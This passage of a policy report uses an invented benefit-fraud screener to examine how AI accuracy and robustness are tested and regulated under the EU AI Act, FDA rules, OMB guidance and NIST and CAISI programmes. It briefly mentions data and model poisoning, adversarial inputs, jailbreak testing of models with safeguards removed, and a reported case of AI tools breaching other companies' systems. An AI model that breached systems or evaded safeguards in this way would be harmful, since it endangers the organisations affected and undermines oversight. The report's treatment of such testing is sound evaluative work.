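| Upper bound | 28 | Over 99 percent | 40 percent |

The lower-bound rule puts the risk of a small test on the supplier, since a screener that complies will fail almost three times in four, while the upper-bound rule puts that risk on honest claimants. Cen and Alur describe the same choice of presumption for audits. The choice also affects how large a test the supplier will want. With 10,000 honest claims, the better screener's chance of passing the lower-bound rule rises to about 70 percent, so its supplier has a reason to pay for more testing. A supplier protected by the upper-bound rule is better off keeping the test small.

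An agency whose examiners can review 5,000 flags a year could still run a test on 10,000 honest claims, because examiners need to check only the flagged claims to count the wrong flags. A random sample of about 10,200 claims contains roughly 10,000 honest ones, and fewer than 300 of the sampled claims would be flagged here. The few frauds among the cleared claims hardly change the number of honest claims. Testing the second rule, on the share of frauds caught, would take much more work.

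The rule should also name its formula. Thirteen wrong flags in 2,000 would pass under the formula above but fail under an exact calculation, which suits rare errors better and allows only 12. The rule should limit retries too. A screener just short of 99 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. If the supplier can submit ten such versions, each tested on new claims, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent.

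### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which older EU laws listed in Annex I require an outside assessment, as they do for many medical devices. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

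If the invented agency were in Europe, its screener would probably be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The act exempts some preparatory tasks, and the supplier might argue that the screener only prepares work for an examiner. But the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and predicting from someone's records whether they are cheating looks very much like profiling. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, and the authorities can ask to see it.

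### What Article 15 requires

Under Article 15 of the act, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack to an "appropriate level", and must keep up that performance for its whole lifetime.

The provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must also deal with the risk that the system's biased outputs become its future training data. For cybersecurity, the system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

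So Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's performance and to meet a minimum that it doesn't quantify. It also lets them choose the metric. The screener's supplier could declare the screener's overall accuracy, which can be high even if it catches little fraud. An authority could object that this metric is inappropriate for fraud detection, but it would have to argue this case by case until a standard specifies how to choose one. A supplier would have reason to contest the objection, because fines for a large company can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

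### How a standard creates a presumption

The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards. The European Commission has asked CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The process works as follows:

1. The Commission sends a request that identifies the legal requirements each standard should cover.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, writes a draft, and national standards bodies invite comments on it.
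3. CEN and CENELEC approve and publish the standard.
4. The Commission checks it against the act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, the law presumes that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

The presumption puts the burden of proof on an authority that doubts the system complies. Providers may comply without following the standard, but then they have to show compliance themselves. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

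Each standard has an annex that maps its clauses to articles of the act, and the presumption covers only what is mapped there. EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the process. Its citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, in any sector. A supplier that follows it gets a presumption about how it manages its work under Article 17, but none about how many honest claimants its screener flags. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN and CENELEC promised consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI", but the standard will provide these only if better-managed suppliers also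 build better systems.

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. The European Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because the standard's concept of risk differs from the AI Act's, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the act protects individuals. For example, a false flag might pose a trivial risk to the screener's supplier but a serious one to the claimant.

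### Who assesses the system

For most uses in Annex III, including benefits, the provider assesses its own system. The screener's supplier would choose the tests, run them, judge the results and sign a declaration of conformity. The exception is biometric systems, which providers can choose to assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

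For products under Annex I, manufacturers follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law. If that law lets them avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they can do so only if they have also followed standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. The missing standards therefore affect who does the testing as well as how they do it.

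Authorities can still check a self-assessed system later and order it off the market. National authorities do this for most systems, but the Commission's AI Office does so for many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office could therefore supervise the screener if a large AI developer sold it directly.

### Where the standards stand

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the European standards that were published or in development in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is one of the drafts that had already gone out for comment. Later entries from standards catalogues have been added to the table, where "prEN" marks a draft.

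| Subject | Standard | Latest recorded stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited, with effect from 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Out for comment, May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Out for comment from 28 May 2026 | CEN |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German edition of the draft, September 2026 | CEN |
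| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | German project opened 4 August 2026 | CEN |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | German project opened 4 August 2026 | CEN |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Out for comment from 7 May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 | CEN |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

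The standards for accuracy and robustness seem to be among the furthest behind. A single draft, prEN 18229-2, once covered both, and CEN lists its comment period as ending in January 2026. Each topic now has its own part, and the number prEN 18229-2 is now used for the part on transparency.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the key standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. The acceleration has not met that target. CMS, a law firm, reports that several committee members warned that accelerating the work could undermine consensus.

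### The new dates

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, largely because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives its official number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The main dates are now:

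- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I
- 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities

The last date matters for the screener because a system already in service when the requirements start to apply is normally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If even one unit was lawfully on the market by then, the supplier can keep selling identical ones. A screener for a public authority has to comply by August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. Any screener whose supplier replaces the model every few months could lose the exemption much sooner.

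The Digital Omnibus also treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the system falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets its conditions. This provision doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, for which the standards are less advanced.

### The dispute over numbers

The parts of the drafts that CEN makes freely available contain no numerical threshold for accuracy, robustness or resistance to attack. The cybersecurity draft has a clause headed "Acceptance criteria", but its text is only in the full draft, which CEN sells. The clause is unlikely to set a single pass mark, because the draft's introduction says that nobody can eliminate every risk and lets providers replace techniques that aren't reasonably attainable if they justify the alternative. The draft does say it will give "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure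 works, and its headings include what testers should assume attackers know, so it may at least require a threat model. CEN describes the accuracy draft as covering concepts, requirements and guidance for every sector, so that draft is also unlikely to set a single figure.

Drafters might leave numbers out of a standard because, according to the JRC, it may be impossible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. The main task is then to make providers show that the metrics and thresholds they choose are appropriate and effective. The JRC says standards should also specify how to measure accuracy reliably and report it. It expects more specific requirements for some types of system, such as those that process language or images.

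The European Commission's own criteria can be used to argue against this approach. Under its checklist for reviewing drafts, standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should include reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. An instruction to choose an appropriate threshold leaves a lot of room for arbitrary choices. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

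The underlying disagreement is about who should make the choice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public can't find out whom the experts work for. The Commission replied that industry's expertise is essential, and cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But a group's share of the experts is weak evidence of its influence, and an "independent" may be a consultant with clients in the industry. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

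The complaint is about the process in general, but it raises a problem for both answers to the threshold question. If the committee sets a number, a private body decides how many honest people a screener may flag, and if it doesn't, each supplier decides. It seems more sensible for the standard to set the test method and the form of the declaration, and for a public authority to set the number for a narrow use like benefit fraud, where it can be held accountable for the result.

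### Medical devices and federal agencies in the US

The US has no general equivalent of Article 15. Individual regulators and purchasers set requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in dealing with products that change. Most medical devices it reviews reach the market after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, a relative threshold. The manufacturer normally has to make a new submission for a significant change.

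Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Its guidance of December 2024 for AI-enabled devices divides the plan into three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, testing, acceptance criteria and how updates reach users.
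3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The manufacturer can then release any update that fits the plan and passes its tests, without going back to the FDA. An update that fails the tests, or gives the device a new intended use, falls outside the plan. The law also requires a competitor that wants to show equivalence to a device with such a plan to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version updated under the plan.

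The rules for federal agencies' own AI are mostly about process. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its impact and test it under conditions that reflect its expected use. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model can test it with queries, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.

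The memorandum sets no required level of accuracy, and the agency doing the testing is usually the one that wants to use the system. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place and must stop using AI that doesn't comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by giving written reasons. The memorandum also doesn't bind state agencies, such as Michigan's unemployment agency.

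The new laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, regulate developers rather than how the models are used. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act, which requires audits, rely heavily on safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. Three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none had become law by then. None of these laws or proposals would limit how many honest claimants a fraud screener may flag.

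### When an update needs new measurement

Under the EU's act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider can therefore plan changes in advance, much as it can with the FDA. But an FDA reviewer approves the plan for a medical device, while the supplier of a benefits screener in Europe would approve its own plan.

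It can be hard to tell when a change is substantial. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but the explanations become useless and many clinicians want a full reassessment.

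Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if there is no change in its function, its requirements, or how well it meets them. This would catch the hospital's changes, which a test of accuracy alone would miss. Taken literally, it would also catch every harmless update, because scores always move a little. The provider therefore has to state in advance how much movement is acceptable. The proposal also combines performance on all the requirements into one level, which seems risky. A screener that caught more frauds but flagged more honest people might stay at the same level, although it had become worse for claimants. Setting a separate limit for each requirement would avoid this.

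A change plan for the screener might allow the supplier to retrain it on new claims or replace the underlying model, provided that each new version, tested on claims it has never seen, passes the 99 percent rule and a rule on frauds caught. The plan would not cover a change that lets a flag stop payments. The limits should apply to the total change since the last full assessment. Otherwise the supplier could make ten changes, none of them substantial on its own, and end up with a very different screener.

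Which tests the agency should repeat depends on what changed. If the supplier replaces the model, the agency should repeat them all, because accuracy, consistency and resistance to attack could each have changed. If the supplier adds a filter for damaged files, the agency mainly needs to count the honest claims the filter rejects and run a new round of attacks. If employers' wage reports come in a new format, the agency should test accuracy on claims that use it.

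The agency can do this only if it hears about the changes. A supplier that builds on another company's model may not know about them either. The act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. If the agency substantially modifies the screener, it takes on the provider's legal duties. The original supplier must then disclose known limitations and provide documentation and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

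These triggers all depend on someone changing the system. A result can also go out of date when the fraudsters change their methods and the system stays the same. The act covers this case by separately requiring providers to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the requirements for systems like the screener begin to apply.

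## How governments can bring missing measurements about

Suppose a state passed a law requiring benefit screeners to resist fraudsters before testers had agreed how to measure resistance. The supplier of the invented screener could choose almost any test, and an official would find it hard to prove that the supplier had broken the law. But if the state waited for a good test, it might wait a long time, because suppliers have little reason to pay for one that no law or buyer requires.

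The cost is also hard to share. Suppose a large, carefully checked set of benefit claims would cost $3 million to build and would save each of the 50 states $200,000 by helping it avoid bad purchases (both figures are invented). Together the states would save $10 million, but a state that paid for the set alone would spend 15 times what it saved. A supplier might be able to pay for it, but would then control the test of its own product and could withhold a poor result.

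### The case for public measurement

In October 2019, more than 150 specialists met at Stanford University to discuss how to measure AI's progress and effects. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) lists six unsolved problems drawn from the talks, including how to measure the risks of systems already in use. Andrew Lohn of the research institute RAND told the meeting that metrics were not yet mature enough to license AI for defence. Licensing would first require someone to work out which tasks differ enough to need separate licences, and how much a system can change before it needs a new licence.

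The economist Susan Athey recommended looking for short-term measures that predict long-term outcomes. An appeal against a fraud finding may take years, so the invented agency could instead judge the screener on examiners' findings in the first month. It would first need to check, using older cases, that such findings are usually upheld on appeal.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, went further and proposed that governments regularly measure AI themselves, as they do inflation. Universities and companies could do some of the work, but governments would set the objectives and hold the core datasets. Officials who learned to measure AI would also be better at writing rules for it. If governments did not do this, they predicted, companies would fund measurement that suited their commercial interests, and governments would make hurried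 laws after unpleasant surprises. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time of the first paper and at Anthropic at the time of the second, so the proposal came partly from the industry that governments would measure.

Governments have since done some of this. The US and Britain have set up centres whose own staff test models, and NIST has begun a shared testing programme that will publish results by model name, much like the public rankings that Whittlestone and Clark wanted. Continuous monitoring of systems in use has advanced less, and NIST's 2026 workshops found no trusted standards for it. The prediction about private interests looks at least partly right. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still depend on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose.

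### Paying for the research

Most directly, a government can pay to develop the missing method. Courts, for example, increasingly need to know whether a recording is a deepfake, but forensic examiners have no standard US guidelines and little reason to trust the existing detection tools, which nobody has benchmarked properly. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) described a plan to recruit forensic experts, find out what they lack, and release a first kit of tools, data and benchmarks that September.

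CAISI, the NIST centre that tests advanced models, has also built an automated system that searches for attacks and measures how much searching it takes to break each model. A supplier would have little reason to build such a system to test its competitors' models.

A company may stop funding a measurement when it loses interest. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a yearly contest that tested how well robots could pick items off shelves. Whittlestone and Clark understood that Amazon ended it because progress was disappointing. For a government, learning that progress is slow is just as useful as learning that it is fast.

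Publicly funded research can still fail if nobody uses it. Whittlestone and Clark warn that a measurement body might not be connected to the right parts of government, and suggest starting with small projects that a particular department has asked for.

### Face recognition tests

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see. Many of the photographs come from government records, such as visa applications and police files.

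The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a pair counts as the same person. It can then make two kinds of error:

false match rate = share of pairs of different people that score above the threshold

false non-match rate = share of pairs of the same person that score below the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches. Testers therefore set each product's threshold to give the same false match rate, such as 1 in 100,000, and compare the false non-match rates.

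Repeating similar tests for years showed how quickly face recognition was improving. In 2018, NIST reported that the best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2 percent of searches of a large database, compared with about 4 percent in 2014. Most of the improvement came from a switch to deep neural networks.

Those averages didn't show who the remaining errors affected. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that commercial software for analysing faces worked less well for some combinations of sex and skin type. IBM responded by updating its product. According to Whittlestone and Clark, the project had built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, and NIST then studied the question on a much larger scale.

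For its 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST tested 189 algorithms. It kept the threshold the same for everyone and calculated error rates separately by sex, age, and race or country of birth. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false non-match rates differed much less. False match rates were generally high for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, but some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs were part of the cause.

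Differences that large matter most in a search. Suppose police compare a photograph with 10,000 people, none of whom is the person they want. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, they can expect 0.1 false matches. At a rate 100 times higher, they can expect ten. (These rates are invented, and real search software doesn't always treat each comparison separately.)

Suppliers now advertise their NIST rankings, and at least one legislature has written the tests into law. Virginia's 2022 law on police use of face recognition requires software that NIST has evaluated, with at least 98 percent true positives on a relevant NIST dataset and minimal differences between demographic groups. The law gives police a measure they didn't have to devise and suppliers can't easily manipulate. But it sets no numerical limit on false matches, which can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Legislators could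 have set one, because NIST had measured false matches too.

Face recognition was easier to measure than open-ended language is. Good records can usually settle whether two photographs show the same person. The software returns one number, so a computer can score millions of comparisons without a human judge. The task also stayed much the same while the software changed, so results from different years are comparable. A chatbot's answer about a benefit claim can be correct in many wordings, partly correct, or correct but misleading to a frightened claimant. The screener falls in between, because its flag is a yes or no, but investigators may disagree about whether the claimant meant to cheat.

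### AITE and its first results

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) announced on 27 July, uses a similar arrangement for a wider range of tasks. An organisation with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and learn how well leading models perform without building its own test. Developers can submit models and compare them with others on the same data. NIST keeps the data sealed to prevent contamination.

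AITE began with three tests. The table combines NIST's *AITE Overview* and *AITE Test Results*, the latter of which gives scores for one openly available model under the name "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better.

| Task | Trials | Metric | Score (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an image shows one quantum dot (a tiny trap for electrons), two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
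| Decide whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public-safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

On the genetics test, the example model scored slightly below the 0.5 that a program would get by giving the same answer every time.

The public-safety score looks much better, but it depends on a debatable choice of costs. The formula in the test's specification, from NIST (2026), is

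score = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate

β = (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

NIST assumes that 1 percent of cases are real events and weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a miss, which makes β 1,980. A model that never raises an alarm scores 1. A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST used these published values, the example model therefore raised no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of the events.

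The interval is then far too narrow, because NIST calculates it by repeatedly resampling the test results, and resampling results that contain no false alarms never produces one. With no false alarms in at most 3,000 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.1 percent. That would add about 2 to the score, so the model could be worse than one that never raises an alarm.

An emergency service might also reject the assumption that wasting a dispatcher's time is 20 times as bad as missing an emergency. If missing an emergency were 20 times as bad as wasting a dispatcher's time, β would be about 5. A public tester can't avoid such choices entirely, but it can also publish the two error rates so that buyers can weigh them for themselves.

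The videos are scripted, and most were filmed from a distance, so they may not resemble real emergencies. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns against expecting similar performance on other data and tasks.

The invented agency could offer AITE its confirmed frauds, if the law allowed it to share them. NIST would protect the claims as controlled information, and suppliers could compete on data they had never seen. The agency might have to wait, because NIST (2026) plans in its road map to reach hundreds of tests over four phases, but will accept only a very limited number of new tests and models in the first. The timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part.

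### Using government purchases

A government can also create demand for testing by refusing to buy untested systems. Suppliers would then have a reason to pay for tests, and the rule could take effect without a new law covering private buyers. Large buyers have the most influence, so the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, is a natural place to start.

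In March 2026, CAISI and GSA signed an agreement covering USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI tools. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes planned guidelines for assessing systems before use and tools for measuring them afterwards. GSA adds that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work, and that other agencies will get checklists. Bordoloi's *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using the platform by June.

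Neither announcement makes a test result a condition of purchase. The agreement makes testing cheaper for agencies that want it, but gives suppliers little new reason to pay for tests. GSA could change that by asking every supplier for the same figures, calculated in the same way. For a screener, these might be its sensitivity and specificity on sealed claims, and the number of claims tested.

Agencies also need to learn from each other's purchases. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, recommended that GSA and the departments of defence, homeland security and veterans affairs require officials to systematically collect lessons from buying AI, and all four agreed. A shared record of such lessons would have helped any state considering buying a system like Michigan's.

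### Testing agreements with developers

Some measurements need access that ordinary customers don't have. CAISI gets it through voluntary agreements. It made the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

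Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the newer agreements let the government test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. In its March briefing, NIST also listed permission to break the usual terms of service, so that testers can try to jailbreak a model. Whittlestone and Clark had said that governments shouldn't need more access than a standard customer gets. Customer access might be enough to measure a finished product's error rate, but not to discover what a model could do without its safeguards.

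In return, developers get expert testing and a chance to fix problems before release. The two sides share the results only with each other, so buyers can't use them to compare models. A developer that dislikes the arrangement can also leave it.

The same problem affects a later set of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. The White House finalised them in August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reports that the official who announced the tests did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

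Other agreements bring in outside testers. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with the centre, which it abbreviates as CAISSI. CAISI's own security tests concentrate on hacking, chemistry and biology. Those are reasonable priorities for national security, but such tests won't measure how many honest claimants the invented agency's screener flags.

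### Drafting standards for others to finish

Private organisations write most technical standards, and reaching consensus can take years. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed this up by writing "zero drafts", early texts that it hands over for others to complete. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. NIST publishes an outline and asks for comments.
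2. It writes a full draft and invites more comments.
3. It gives the draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the US in international work on AI standards.
4. If that committee proposes the draft and the international subcommittee accepts it, the usual negotiations begin.

After the handover, NIST has no more influence than a typical contributor. By March 2026 it had published outlines for two drafts, one on testing and one on documenting datasets and models, but had not yet released the full texts.

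This approach lets people comment without joining a standards committee, which can take a lot of time and money. But the testing draft won't settle many arguments about measurement. NIST decided to write a general framework without detailed methods because the field was changing too fast.

That caution is sensible. If a standard had adopted keyword matching, which badly overstated the success of some attacks in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, everyone following it would have produced comparable but misleading results. A general framework such as NIST's TEVV-Athlon avoids this mistake but doesn't make different testers' results comparable. It might be better to standardise the stable parts now, such as reporting the number of attempts and the sample size, and give any particular judge or attack a short expiry date.

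### Agreeing on methods between countries

A supplier that sells in ten countries may face ten different tests, and each government may have to repeat work another has already done. CAISI founded what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in November 2024 to improve the methods governments share. Its members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. In February 2026 they published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they hadn't settled, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The fuller guidance on running benchmarks followed in July.

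Countries can agree on how to measure something without agreeing on what result is acceptable. Two countries could, for example, measure a screener's false flags in the same way and still set different limits. But the Network has no power to make members use its methods, and members have other aims. NIST promised in its announcement that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. China, which develops most of the best open-weight models, isn't a member.

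### Small firms, large firms and things that are hard to count

Testing has fixed costs that are easier for large firms to bear. If a required test costs $200,000, a supplier with 100 customers pays $2,000 per customer, while one with four pays $50,000 (again, invented figures). But a shared standard can also help small firms, because passing one test is cheaper than satisfying every customer separately. Lane (2026) makes this point in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, but also warns that governments can use technical standards to keep foreign competitors out. Public testing like AITE's could reduce the burden on small suppliers if they don't have to wait years for a place.

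Large firms can also afford to send more experts to the committees that write standards. Whittlestone and Clark feared that without active government involvement, companies would be evaluating their own work. Zero drafts may help at the beginning, but NIST gives up its special role before the final bargaining, when a company has the most reason to push for an easier test. A government that wants a strict standard could keep control of the final text or write the important numbers into its own purchasing rules.

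Public measurement can go wrong even without lobbying. At the Stanford workshop, the researcher Rachel Thomas warned that metrics tend to capture what is easy to measure instead of real impact. AITE's first tests all have short answers that a computer can mark. If budgets and attention follow the available scores, agencies may learn a lot about how well a screener reads payslips but very little about whether honest people have stopped claiming benefits because they fear being accused. Governments could reserve some money for interviews, surveys and investigations of complaints, even if these never produce a ranking.

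### Whether a standard has had any effect

Publishing a standard doesn't show that it helped anyone. Lane, an economist who wrote her proposal for NIST, found very little earlier work on whether standards achieve their goals, and even less for new technologies such as AI. She suggests setting out beforehand how the experts' time and drafting are supposed to lead to a finished document, its adoption and the final benefits. In one of her examples, errors in combining benefit and earnings records can lead an agency to refuse people help or overpay them. A standard for measuring those errors would succeed if fewer people were wrongly refused help or overpaid.

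The evaluator also needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. A common method, *difference in differences*, compares the change among those who adopted the standard with the change among those who didn't:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose some states adopt a testing standard for fraud screeners, and the share of honest claimants the screeners flag falls from 5 to 3 percent. In the other states, it falls from 5 to 3.5 percent over the same period because the models have improved everywhere. On these figures, the standard accounts for only half a percentage point of the two-point drop. Even that estimate may be too high, because states that volunteer for a standard may be better run and might have improved faster anyway.

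Lane treats adoption as the main outcome to measure at first, since a standard that nobody uses can't do much good. Evaluators could look at sales and downloads, citations, surveys, and whether published documents follow the standard. But a supplier can download a standard without following it, or follow it without improving its screener. Adoption figures are therefore most useful for explaining why a standard failed. If few suppliers adopted it, it may have been too complicated or too late, but if nearly all did and claimants were no better off, it probably had the wrong requirements.

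Lane acknowledges that many evaluations won't give a clear answer, because there may be too few cases or too many other changes at the same time. Final benefits can also take a long time to appear, and in agricultural research, returns most often took 11 to 20 years. Lane is less cautious in one passage, where she describes standards developed with their future users as "inevitably" increasing innovation and trust. This assumes what an evaluation should test, and she recommends elsewhere that independent outsiders do the evaluating.

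Evaluating a programme need not cost much compared with the programme itself. Lane cites a US task force that recommended spending $5 million a year to evaluate a proposed AI research body with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. The evaluation would take a little over 1 percent of that budget.

The best evaluations of a standard begin before it takes effect. Europe still has time for this, because the AI Act's requirements for benefit screeners don't apply until December 2027. Authorities could start counting how many honest claimants the existing screeners flag. Screeners that public bodies already use have until August 2030 to comply if they remain unchanged, so they could serve as an imperfect comparison group for new ones for more than two years.
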